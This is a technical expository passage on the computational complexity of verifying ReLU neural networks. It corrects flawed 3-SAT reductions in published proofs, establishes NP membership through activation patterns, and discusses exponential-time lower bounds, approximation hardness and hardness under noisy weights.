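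Since some of these inputs are still slightly fractional, the proof has to show that rounding them does no harm. Let δ be the largest distance from 0 or 1 that the gadget allows. Round each input to the nearer of the two values and call the result the rounded assignment. A literal that is true under this assignment has a value of at least 1 − δ in the network, and a false literal has a value of at most δ. The clause gadget computes min(1, sum), so

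- a true clause has an output between 1 − δ and 1, because at least one literal contributes 1 − δ or more;
- a false clause has an output of at most 3δ, because each of its three literals contributes at most δ.

If all clauses are true, the total is at least m(1 − δ). If at least one is false, the total is at most (m − 1) + 3δ, even when the other m − 1 clauses all output 1. The threshold m(1 − δ) separates the two cases if

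(m − 1) + 3δ < m(1 − δ)

Subtracting m − 1 from both sides gives 3δ < 1 − mδ, and therefore δ < 1/(m + 3).

With δ = ε, this is the condition in the 2017 proof. The tolerance calculation in that proof was correct, but it assumed that the inputs were close to 0 or 1, which the gadget did not guarantee. The repaired gadget keeps each input within ε/2 of 0 or 1, so the condition becomes ε < 2/(m + 3), the bound in the journal version. Changing only the lower limit of the gadget's range, while keeping the 2017 threshold and bound on ε, also repairs the proof, because the inputs are then closer to 0 or 1 than the calculation assumes.

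For formula B with ε = 0.05, the allowed inputs are within 0.025 of 0 or 1. Their highest possible total is 7 + 3 × 0.025 = 7.075, below 7.6. Too large a tolerance would allow false violations again. If δ were 0.1, slightly above 1/11, the input (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) would give 0.3 for the clause x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 and 1 for each of the other seven. The total of 7.3 would exceed the threshold of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2.

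The query can keep the constraint y = m instead of relaxing the threshold, because a satisfying assignment is itself an allowed input and gives a total of exactly m. A false clause would then have to output 1 while its literals add up to at most 3δ, which is impossible for any δ below ⅓, however many clauses the formula has. With the relaxed threshold, ε has to shrink as the formula grows, but this does not make the reduction slow, because 1/(m + 4) is small enough and its denominator has only about log₂ m binary digits.

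### Truth values as signs

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018), published a year after Reluplex, gives another reduction from 3-SAT. It addresses the more general problem of finding the range of values that a function of the network's outputs can take. The reduction encodes true as 1 and false as −1 and treats any other input as true or false according to its sign, so it needs no gadget to exclude inputs between the two truth values.

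Sälzer and Lange object that the signs of two numbers do not always determine the sign of their sum. For example, −3 and −1 have the same sign, but 2 + (−3) is negative and 2 + (−1) is positive. A network that added up raw inputs could therefore produce different results for two inputs that represent the same assignment.

This warning about sign encodings is sound, but the network that Ruan and colleagues describe does not have this particular problem. Its first hidden layer splits each input v into max(0, v) for the plain literal and max(0, −v) for the negated one. A clause node then adds the values of its three literals. None of these values is negative, so they cannot cancel, and the sum is positive exactly when at least one of them is.

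The mistake is in the statement that connects the network to the formula. The output layer negates the clause sums, and a final function w takes the largest negated sum. So w is negative if every clause sum is positive, and 0 if at least one clause sum is 0. Ruan and colleagues claim that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0. But the all-zero input makes every clause sum 0, so w can reach 0 for every formula, and no formula would be satisfiable by their criterion.

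The claim is still false if the all-zero input is excluded. In formula A, the input (−1, −1, −1, −1) makes all variables false, so the sum for the first clause, x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3, is 0 and w = 0, even though other assignments satisfy the formula. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment satisfies it, but "w cannot reach 0" requires every assignment to satisfy it.

The proof's rounding step has a smaller error. The step replaces each input of 0 or more with 1 and each negative input with −1, and this is supposed to never change whether w is 0. For formula A, the all-zero input gives w = 0 but rounds to (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives w = −1.

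Both errors disappear if the claim is that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w is negative for some input. A satisfying assignment, written with 1 and −1, makes every clause sum at least 1, so w is at most −1. Conversely, if w is negative at some input, every clause has a literal with a positive value, and the signs of the inputs make those literals true. An input of exactly 0 can count as either true or false, because it contributes nothing to any clause. With this correction, the construction doesn't need a gadget to force the inputs to be Boolean. The network in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* doesn't need one either, because no real input does better than the Boolean input it rounds to.

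### Checks that expose such errors

Testing Boolean inputs would not have revealed the 2017 error, because the flawed gadget gives a permitted output at both 0 and 1 and the rest of the network is correct there. The quickest useful test is the midpoint between the two truth values. At x = ½, the 2017 gadget outputs 0, which its constraint accepts, while the repaired constraints reject this input. In an encoding with 1 and −1, the midpoint is 0, which is a counterexample to the claim about w.

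The choice of test formula also matters, because a reduction that answers "yes" to everything looks correct on every satisfiable formula. IITD Winter Systems School's *Lab Assignment* (2023) asks students to extend the construction to inputs in [0, 1] and warns them that the discussion in the Reluplex appendix "is not complete". They then encode a formula with five variables and five clauses and run Z3, a general-purpose solver for logic and arithmetic. Setting all five variables to 0 satisfies that formula, so a student who copied the 2017 gadget would still get the correct answer and would notice a problem only if Z3 returned fractional values. Formula B would expose the error, because any violation would be wrong.

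The two directions of an "if and only if" also need separate checks, both for each gadget and for the whole reduction. In the 2017 gadget, an input near 0 or 1 does give an output in [0, ε]. But the reduction depends on the converse, that an output in [0, ε] implies an input near 0 or 1, and this is false.

Checking the converse also reveals an error in the 2022 article by Sälzer and Lange. One of their variants has a separate output for each clause sum, which must be at least 1, and a single output z that adds up all the bool gadgets and must equal 0. It places no constraints on the inputs. Boolean inputs make z equal 0, but so can non-Boolean inputs, because a positive value from an input outside [0, 1] can cancel negative values from fractional inputs.

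For example, adding the clause x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x4 to formula B leaves it unsatisfiable, but the input (½, ½, ½, 5/2) meets all the constraints. The first three bool gadgets output −½ each and the fourth outputs 3/2, so z = 0. The clause sums are 1.5 for the eight original clauses and 3.5 for the new one. The error does not appear with formula B alone, because its smallest clause sum always equals −z, which is too small when z = 0. Restricting the inputs to [0, 1] fixes the variant, since no bool gadget can then output a positive value. Giving each variable its own output zi, as in the 2021 version, also works.

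## Membership in NP and the running time it implies

NP-hardness only sets a lower limit on difficulty. The halting problem, which asks whether a computer program ever stops, is also NP-hard, and no algorithm solves it. The reduction from 3-SAT therefore leaves open whether violation queries are about as hard as 3-SAT or much harder. They are NP-complete only if they also belong to NP, that is, if every "yes" answer has a short proof.

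### The gap in the 2017 argument

The 2017 proof takes two sentences to show that the problem is in NP. The certificate for a "yes" answer is a violating input, which can be checked by running the network and comparing the result with the constraints.

Sälzer and Lange agree that this check is fast relative to the combined length of the network, the constraints and the input. But the length of the input must also be polynomial in the length of the query, and the 2017 argument puts no limit on how many digits an input needs. Inputs are real numbers, some of which cannot be written as fractions. Without a limit, the argument does not even give a procedure guaranteed to find a violation eventually when one exists. The 2021 journal version repaired the hardness half but not this gap.

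The gap would matter if nodes could multiply their inputs. The constraint x² = 2 forces x to be irrational, and squaring the number 2 fifty times in a row gives a number with about 2^50 binary digits. ReLU nodes can only scale and add, and fifty doublings of 1 give 2^50, which has just 51 binary digits. So a limit is plausible for ReLU networks, but it needs a proof. (With other activation functions or number formats, membership in NP can fail or remain unknown.)

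### Guessing an activation pattern

Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, the activation pattern. For each ReLU node, it records a 1 if the node passes its total on and a 0 if it outputs zero. A network with r ReLU nodes has patterns of r bits, so the certificate is always short. To check it, one builds a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in real variables:

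1. Introduce a variable for every input and for the output of every node, and copy the query's input and output constraints.
2. For each node without a ReLU, add the equation "output = total", where the total is the node's weighted sum plus its bias.
3. For each ReLU node marked 1, add "total ≥ 0" and "output = total". For each one marked 0, add "total ≤ 0" and "output = 0".
4. Decide whether any real numbers meet all these conditions.

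Known algorithms carry out the last step in polynomial time, and the program is small because each node adds at most one equation and one inequality.

A violation exists exactly when at least one pattern gives a solvable program. If the program for some pattern has a solution, the equations force every variable to equal the value the network computes, so the input part of the solution is a violation. Conversely, if a violation exists, we can run the network on it and mark each ReLU node 1 if its total is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The computed values then solve the program for this pattern.

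Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities such as y > t, but one can replace this constraint with y ≥ t + u, where 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, and maximise u. The strict inequality has a solution exactly when the maximum is positive. For output constraints joined by "or", the certificate can also specify which alternative holds. Violations of the "strong right" property of the collision-avoidance networks therefore have short certificates, even though the property needs four separate violation queries.

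Adding a 0/1 variable for each ReLU node would also avoid the guess, by turning the query into a mixed-integer linear program. Sälzer and Lange point out that this translation needs a bound on every node's total, and that such bounds are guaranteed only if the query bounds every input.

### An example with two ReLU nodes

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden nodes:

h1 = max(0, 3x − 1), h2 = max(0, 2 − 4x), y = h1 + h2

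Suppose an output of at most 3/5 is forbidden. For the pattern (1, 1), in which both nodes pass their totals on, the linear program is

- 3x − 1 ≥ 0 and h1 = 3x − 1
- 2 − 4x ≥ 0 and h2 = 2 − 4x
- y = h1 + h2, y ≤ 3/5 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

The inequalities for the two nodes restrict x to between 1/3 and 1/2. In that range y = 1 − x, which is at most 3/5 when x is at least 2/5, so any x from 2/5 to 1/2 is a violation. The table shows all four patterns.

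| Pattern (h1, h2) | Range of x | y | y ≤ 3/5 requires | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/3 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | 1 − x | x ≥ 2/5 | 2/5 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 3x − 1 | x ≤ 8/15 | 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 8/15 |
| (0, 1) | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/3 | 2 − 4x | x ≥ 7/20 | none |
| (0, 0) | x ≤ 1/3 and x ≥ 1/2 | 0 | nothing further | none |

The pattern (0, 0) would give a forbidden output of 0, but no input switches both nodes off. The input x = 1/2 appears under two patterns because the total at h2 is exactly 0 there, so the node outputs 0 whether it is marked on or off.

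### A short violating input after all

In the example, the input √2 − 1, about 0.414, is a violation, but it is irrational, so the 2017 check could not have started if someone had guessed it. The input 2/5 is also a violation and is easy to write down.

This is always possible. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one that is also the solution of a system of linear equations obtained by turning some of the inequalities into equations. In the example, x = 2/5 comes from replacing y ≤ 3/5 with y = 3/5. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants. Clearing the denominators makes every entry an integer. A determinant with k rows and entries of size at most M is a sum of k! products, each of size at most M^k, so its size is at most k!·M^k. It therefore has at most about k·log₂(kM) binary digits, which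 is polynomial in the length of the program.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit bound of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. If the network has d inputs and a description of N bits, every full-dimensional region of inputs with the same activation pattern contains a point whose coordinates all lie between −2^B and 2^B, where B = 4d²(d + 1)(N + 1). For three inputs and 1,000 bits, B is 144,144. The bound is very loose, but B is polynomial in d and N, which is enough for membership in NP.

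So every query that has a violating input has one of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange obtained this bound, which the 2017 argument lacked, as a corollary of their proof. A violating input is therefore a valid certificate, and it is easier to check than an activation pattern.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* derives membership in NP from a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem covers statements about real numbers that involve addition and comparison but no products of variables, and it shows that deciding whether such a statement is true is in NP if the only quantifier is "there is". "There is an input that violates the property" is a statement of this kind.

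### Proofs of safety

Membership and hardness together make the violation query NP-complete, so the opposite question, whether a network is safe, is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that hardness holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Suppose every safe network had a safety proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. One could then prove that a formula is unsatisfiable by building its network and presenting the safety proof. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, which would put every problem in coNP into NP and make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, then for any fixed format of checkable proofs, some safe networks have no short proof.

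The activation patterns give a proof of safety, but usually a long one. Lowering the threshold in the two-node example so that only outputs of at most 2/5 are forbidden makes the network safe, because each of the four linear programs then contains a contradiction. For the pattern (1, 1), adding 1 − x ≤ 2/5 to x ≤ 1/2 gives 1 ≤ 9/10. Every unsolvable linear program has a short refutation of this kind, in which multiples of its constraints add up to a false statement. But a network with r ReLU nodes may need 2^r refutations, one for each activation pattern.

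Some safe networks have much shorter proofs, since one argument can cover many patterns. In the example, a single calculation replaces all four refutations. Under every pattern, h1 is at least 3x − 1 and h2 is at least 2 − 4x, so 4h1 + 3h2 ≥ (12x − 4) + (6 − 12x) = 2. Since h2 is never negative, 4y = 4h1 + 4h2 is also at least 2, so y is at least 1/2.

### Trying every pattern

The membership proof also gives an algorithm, which solves the linear program for each of the 2^r patterns and reports a violation if any of these programs has a solution. Its running time is 2^r times a polynomial, which is polynomial if the number of ReLU nodes is bounded or grows only logarithmically with the network's size. This holds for any number of inputs and of nodes without a ReLU. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU nodes and not from the infinite choice of inputs.

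The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU nodes each, so 2^r is about 2 × 10^90. Branch-and-bound programs avoid checking most of these patterns individually by ruling out many at once. For networks built from formulas, trying every pattern takes even more work than trying every assignment. The network for formula A has 11 ReLU nodes and therefore 2,048 patterns, but the formula has only 16 assignments.

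Most patterns never occur when a network has few inputs. In the two-node example, the points 1/3 and 1/2 cut the line into three pieces, each with its own pattern, and no input produces the fourth pattern. In general, a hidden layer of w nodes cuts d-dimensional space into at most about w^d regions. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds these regions layer by layer, cutting each region from one layer with the nodes of the next. With h hidden layers of at most w nodes, it decides a violation query in w^(hd) time, up to a polynomial factor. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes, so w^(hd) is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far below 2^300 but still too large to be practical.

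### The exponential time hypothesis and a lower bound

Froese and colleagues state the exponential time hypothesis as the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The hypothesis rules out even an algorithm that takes about 2^√n steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than 2^n. In the slightly stronger original version, there is a constant s > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(sn) time.

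Applying this bound to networks requires comparing r with n. The network from the completed hardness proof has r = m + 2n ReLU nodes. A formula can have on the order of n³ clauses, so r can also be of order n³, and a bound of 2^(sn) then becomes only about 2^(c·∛r) for some constant c. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves an earlier result of similar form. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can approximate the robustness of a network with r hidden nodes in 2^o(r^c) time, for some fixed c > 0.

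The sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane handles formulas with too many clauses by replacing them with formulas that have fewer. For every constant a > 0 there is a constant K such that the lemma turns any 3-SAT formula on n variables into a list of at most 2^(an) formulas on the same variables, each with at most Kn clauses. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one formula on the list is. Producing the list takes 2^(an) time, up to a polynomial factor.

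Now suppose a complete verifier answers every violation query in 2^(cr) time, up to a polynomial factor. One could then solve 3-SAT as follows:

1. Apply the lemma with a = s/3, which gives at most 2^(sn/3) formulas with at most Kn clauses each.
2. Build the network for each formula. It has at most Kn + 2n = (K + 2)n ReLU nodes.
3. Run the verifier on each network, which takes 2^(c(K+2)n) time per network.

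The total time is 2^(sn/3 + c(K+2)n), up to a polynomial factor. Setting c = s/(3(K + 2)) makes the exponent 2sn/3. For large n this is faster than the hypothesis allows, so no complete verifier can run in 2^(cr) time for this c.

The argument requires the network's size to grow at most linearly with the number of clauses, m. If the reduction needed m² nodes, the bound would be only 2^(c√r). Other encodings also meet this condition, such as the one in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), which uses 4m + 1 ReLU nodes.

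The upper bound of 2^r and the lower bound of 2^(cr) are both exponential in r, but the constant c may be tiny, because K can be very large. The hypothesis might allow a verifier that takes 1.01^r steps, which is only about 20 steps for r = 300. The lower bound therefore describes how the worst-case running time grows and does not predict the running time for any particular network. It would also lose its justification if someone refuted the hypothesis.

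The bound is also consistent with the algorithm that lists regions, which takes polynomial time when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. The networks in the reduction have one input per variable, so their number of inputs grows with the formula. Froese and colleagues also prove that, under the same hypothesis and for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of w in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d.

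## Networks with a margin: approximate answers and noisy weights

The completed hardness proof depends on exact equalities. A violation needs y = m and zi = 0 for every variable, and a tiny error in a weight can make this impossible. If the output bias is m − 0.001 instead of m, y never reaches m, and the query has no violation even when the formula is satisfiable. This proof alone therefore doesn't rule out that the problem becomes easy once small errors are allowed.

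Verification remains NP-hard when small errors in the outputs are allowed. Suppose a verifier accepts any y of at least m − t and any zi between −t and t. Each input is then within t of 0 or 1. The total for an unsatisfiable formula is at most m − 1 + 3t, by the same rounding calculation as for the repaired 2017 gadget. This is below m − t whenever t is less than ¼, so a tolerance of 0.1 on every output changes no answers.

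This tolerance stays the same however large the network is. For a formula with 500 clauses, the totals 499 and 500 differ by only 0.2%, and small errors in 500 clause gadgets can add up to more than 1. Whether the problem stays hard under such errors depends on the margin, the distance between the threshold in the safety property and the largest output the network can reach on an unsatisfiable formula. Two constructions from 2026 make the margin easy to calculate because their largest output always occurs at a Boolean input. Neither needs a Boolean-forcing gadget.

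### The CNF network

The first construction comes from *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, which calls it the CNF network, after conjunctive normal form, the "and" of "or"s in which 3-SAT formulas are written. In the original network, x and ¬x are both half true at x = ½. The CNF network gives the two literals these values instead:

value of x = 2·max(0, x − ½) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

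value of ¬x = 2·max(0, ½ − x) − 2·max(0, −x)

| Input x | −1 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Value of ¬x | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both values stay between 0 and 1 for every real input, and at most one is positive. At x = ½ both are 0, so neither literal is true.

Each clause gadget caps the sum s of its three literal values at 1 by computing max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), and the output node adds the results. The network has 4n ReLU nodes in its first hidden layer, 2m in its second, and one output node.

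On a Boolean input, true literals have value 1 and false literals have value 0, so the network outputs the number of true clauses, as the original network does.

Any other input can be rounded by setting each coordinate to 1 if it is greater than ½ and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the rounded assignment makes a clause false. If the clause contains the plain literal x, then x rounded to 0, so x is at most ½ and the literal's value is 0. If it contains ¬x, then x is greater than ½ and the value of ¬x is again 0. All three literals therefore have the value 0, and so does the clause. Every other clause contributes at most 1, so the output is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment makes true, which is the network's output on the rounded input.

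So no real input gives a larger output than the best assignment. The largest output is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not. For formula B, the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, the largest output is 7 and the target is 8. Two inputs that were false violations in the original network now fall well below the target. The output at (½, ½, ½) drops from 8 to 0, and the output at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) is now 2.4.

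The violation query needs only the constraint y ≥ m − ½, with no constraints on the inputs and no extra outputs. A program that estimated the network's largest output with an error below ½ could therefore decide 3-SAT.

Since rounding leaves a coordinate of 0 or 1 unchanged, the property also holds when the query fixes some inputs at Boolean values. The largest output is then m if some assignment of the remaining variables satisfies the formula, and at most m − 1 otherwise. In formula A, fixing x2 = 1, x3 = 0 and x4 = 0 makes the clause ¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4 false, so no choice of x1 gives an output above 2.

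### Relative errors

An approximation algorithm with factor C returns a number between 1/C times the true maximum and the true maximum. To distinguish m from m − 1 on the CNF network, it would need C to be below m/(m − 1), which is very close to 1 for large m.

Ending the network with the in-network test, max(0, y − (m − 1)), removes this requirement, because the largest output is then 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for an unsatisfiable one. An algorithm that approximates the largest output within a factor of C must return at least 1/C in the first case and 0 in the second, so it decides 3-SAT however large C is. Approximating the largest output of a ReLU network within any factor is therefore NP-hard.

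Froese and colleagues prove this for networks with a single hidden layer, starting from a graph problem called Multicolored Clique. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. Their network has k inputs. If such a group exists, the network's largest output is K = k + k(k − 1)/2, the number of nodes plus edges in the group. Otherwise, it is at most K − 1. For k = 4, the largest output is 10 if the group exists and at most 9 if it does not. Lowering the output bias by K − 1 changes these values to 1 and at most 0, so approximating the largest output within any factor would be enough to determine whether the group exists.

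In both constructions, subtracting a constant makes the ratio between the two cases arbitrarily large but leaves their difference at 1. Noise in the weights shifts the output by an absolute amount, which the subtraction does not reduce. For the problem to stay hard under noise, the difference between the two cases has to be larger.

### Four ReLU nodes per clause

The second construction, from Soltanalian, has one hidden layer and restricts every input to the range from 0 to 1. Literals have their original values, x and 1 − x. A clause with literal values q1, q2 and q3 contributes

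⅔·[max(0, q1 − ½) + max(0, q2 − ½) + max(0, q3 − ½)] − max(0, (q1 + q2 + q3)/3 − ⅓)

The first three ReLU nodes, one per literal, reward literals that are more than half true. The fourth, the overflow node, takes back the reward for second and third true literals. On Boolean inputs, each clause contributes ⅓ if it is true and 0 if it is false:

| True literals | From the three literal nodes | From the overflow node | Clause contribution |
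|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | −⅔ | ⅓ |

The output is the sum of these contributions, so on a Boolean input it is one third of the number of true clauses. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs cannot do better, which gives the identity

largest output = (m − fewest falsified clauses) / 3

where "fewest" means the smallest number of clauses that any assignment makes false. His proof adds up the literals of the whole formula, but one can also check each clause separately. Round every input of ½ or more to 1 and every smaller input to 0.

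- If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, each of its literals has a value of at most ½. The three literal nodes output 0, and the overflow node can only lower the total, so the clause contributes at most 0.
- If the rounded assignment makes a clause true, the clause contributes at most ⅓. For any q between 0 and 1, ⅔·max(0, q − ½) is at most q/3. This is clear for q ≤ ½, where the left side is 0, and for larger q it says that (2q − 1)/3 ≤ q/3, which holds because q ≤ 1. The three literal nodes therefore contribute at most L = (q1 + q2 + q3)/3. Subtracting max(0, L − ⅓) from L leaves the smaller of L and ⅓.

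The output at any input is therefore at most one third of the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies, and it equals that value at the rounded input. The argument uses q ≤ 1, so this network needs its input bounds, whereas the CNF network works on all real inputs.

Every assignment falsifies exactly one clause of formula B, so its largest output is 7/3, compared with 8/3 for any satisfiable formula with eight clauses. At the midpoint (½, ½, ½), all the literal nodes are off and each overflow node subtracts 1/6, so the output is −4/3.

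Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. He found the smallest number of falsified clauses by trying every assignment, and he found the largest output with a separate optimisation program. The two sides of the identity agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴.

### A margin that grows with the formula

An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that falsifies only one of its clauses. The two networks then separate it from a satisfiable formula by only 1 and ⅓, respectively. A larger difference requires formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, and telling these two kinds apart must also be NP-hard.

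Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even if every clause has exactly three literals. An algorithm for this task may give any answer on formulas of neither kind.

The proof uses probabilistically checkable proofs, in which a checker reads a few randomly chosen bits of a long written proof. In Håstad's version, the checker reads three bits and accepts if at least one has the right value, just as a clause is satisfied if at least one of its literals is true. The new formula has a variable for each bit of the written proof and a clause for each check. If the original formula is satisfiable, some written proof passes every check; otherwise, every written proof fails nearly one check in eight.

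The fraction 7/8 cannot be lower. A random assignment makes a clause on three different variables false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7m/8 clauses on average, and some assignment does at least that well. Formula B reaches this limit, since every assignment satisfies exactly 7/8 of its clauses. An algorithm can quickly find an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of a formula's clauses by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of true clauses.

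In Soltanalian's network, the largest output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (7/8 + ε)·m/3 if no assignment satisfies more than a 7/8 + ε fraction of its clauses. Approximating the largest output within any constant factor below 8/7 is therefore NP-hard on these networks, while the variable-by-variable method achieves 8/7. Earlier work on 3-SAT had ruled out factors only up to about 80/77.

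The any-factor result is stronger about ratios, but here the difference between the two cases is close to m/24 even though all weights and biases inside the network lie between −1 and 1. A program that estimated the largest output to within m/50 would still decide 3-SAT. For m = 6,000, that allows an error of up to 120 in an output of at most 2,000.

### Noise in every weight

A worst-case network might be hard to verify only because its weights satisfy exact relations, in which case adding random noise to them would make it easy. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to study such effects. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and one averages the running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis helped explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its slow worst cases. Since Reluplex extends the simplex method,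 one might hope for a similar result for verification.

Soltanalian's noise model adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias. It then rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits and clips it to the range from −2 to 2. The input bounds and the threshold stay the same. The theorem uses σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, for networks of every size.

Taking ε = 1/40 in Håstad's theorem gives formulas that are either satisfiable or have at most 9/10 of their clauses satisfiable at once. The largest output is then m/3 = 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second. With the threshold at 19m/60, the margin is m/60 on both sides. The noise can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least m/60 at some input.

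To bound this movement, Soltanalian calculates how much each parameter can affect the output:

| Parameter | Largest change in the output per unit of change |
|---|---|
| Incoming weight or bias of a hidden node | 2 |
| Outgoing weight of a literal node | ½ |
| Outgoing weight of an overflow node | ⅔ |
| Output bias | 1 |

The first row holds because inputs are at most 1, a ReLU never increases a change in its input, and clipping keeps the outgoing weight at 2 or less. The next two rows give the largest value each kind of node can output.

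A literal node has one incoming weight, one bias and one outgoing weight, so the three literal nodes of a clause contribute 3 × (2 + 2 + ½) = 13½. The overflow node has up to three incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, and contributes at most 8⅔. The total is about 22.2 per clause. For a formula with m ≥ 64 clauses, the total for the whole network is at most 23m, including the few parameters that do not belong to a clause.

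The average size of a Gaussian error is about 0.8σ. Even if every error pushed the output in the same direction, the expected movement would be at most 23m × 0.8 × 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.009m, which is a little over half the margin of 0.0167m. This bound is a sum of many independent errors, so it is usually close to its average. A standard inequality for Gaussian noise shows that it reaches the margin with probability at most e^(−m/8). Copying the formula 64 times, with new variables for each copy, ensures that m is at least 64 without changing the fraction of clauses that can be true. The noisy network then gives the same answer as the original with probability above 0.9996.

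### Why a fixed margin would not be enough

The noise level σ can stay constant because the margin and the total effect of the parameters both grow in proportion to m. If the margin were fixed, the bound on the output's movement would eventually exceed it as the network grew, unless σ shrank like 1/m. Independent errors partly cancel, but at a fixed input their sum still typically grows like √m, so it would eventually exceed a fixed margin too.

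Multiplying all the weights by a large number would make the noise relatively small, but the theorem rules this out by requiring the original weights and biases to lie between −1 and 1. Repeating every clause many times does not help either, because it increases the margin and the total effect of the noise by the same factor.

Soltanalian illustrates the difference with networks made of up to 128 separate blocks. In one family, every block encodes formula B. In the other, one block encodes B and the rest encode a satisfiable formula of the same size. He measures the noise level at which the bound still guarantees the right answer half the time. As the number of blocks grows from 1 to 128, this level barely changes in the first family, from 0.00115 to 0.00113, but falls from 0.00115 to 0.0000085 in the second.

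The bound is conservative because it assumes all errors act together. When Soltanalian computed the actual maxima of noisy blocks, the answers were often still right under much stronger noise. At σ = 0.042, about 86 times the level in the theorem, the answer was right for 69.5% of single blocks and 99.1% of networks with 128 blocks. At σ = 0.063, accuracy no longer approached 100% as networks grew, because the noise shifted the maxima systematically and adding blocks increased the shift.

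### What follows for complete verifiers

Adding noise uses random numbers, so the conclusion involves BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time), the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as one likes. Most specialists expect BPP to equal P, so they consider it very unlikely that BPP contains all of NP.

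Suppose a complete verifier had an expected running time, averaged over the noise, that was polynomial for every original network. One could then decide 3-SAT as follows:

1. Apply Håstad's reduction to the formula and copy the result 64 times.
2. Build the network and add random noise to its weights and biases.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if it reports a violation, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

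The noise changes the answer with probability below 0.0004. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 0.01, because a running time can exceed 100 times its average in at most one case in 100. Coin flips can only approximate Gaussian noise, which adds another 0.01 to the error probability. The total is well below 1/3, so such a verifier would put 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in BPP. No such verifier exists unless NP ⊆ BPP.

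The noise can be approximated because rounding leaves each weight with only polynomially many possible values. The rounding must also be finer than the noise, so Soltanalian adds one hidden node that never switches on and has a weight of 2⁻²⁰. This weight forces the network to use at least 20 binary digits, and the node is the extra one in the count of 4m + 1.

In this theorem the noise is random and fixed before the verifier starts, so the question is still whether some input gives a forbidden output. Whether any small change to the weights could make a network unsafe is a different problem, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* treats separately.

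### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee of fast verification that covers every original network. Only the noise is random, and the original network still comes from a formula chosen to be hard, so we cannot use the theorem to predict how long a verifier takes on a trained network. A particular verifier may still benefit from noise, and there may still be fast methods for special classes, such as networks with a fixed number of inputs.

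The networks in the proof are also far too large to build. Håstad's reduction represents u bits by a codeword of 2^(2^u) bits, an encoding he calls "very wasteful". For a fixed ε, u is constant, so the reduction takes polynomial time, but 2^(2^u) is still enormous.

Soltanalian's report is a single-author preprint, and he discloses that he used language models "substantially" to explore and audit proofs, design experiments and draft the text. It therefore helps to know how a reader can check each step. The clause table, the rounding argument, the effects of the parameters and the final sum of error probabilities can be checked by hand with school algebra. Håstad's theorem and the inequality for Gaussian noise are established results. The treatment of rounding and of sampling the noise with coin flips is more technical and needs a closer reading. An error in one of the constants would probably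 change only the permitted noise level, because the margin and the total effect of the parameters would still both grow in proportion to m.

A second construction in the same report leads to a similar conclusion and is even easier to check. It starts from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each node of the graph, and it adds up |xi − xj| over all edges, using two ReLU nodes per edge:

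|xi − xj| = max(0, xi − xj) + max(0, xj − xi)

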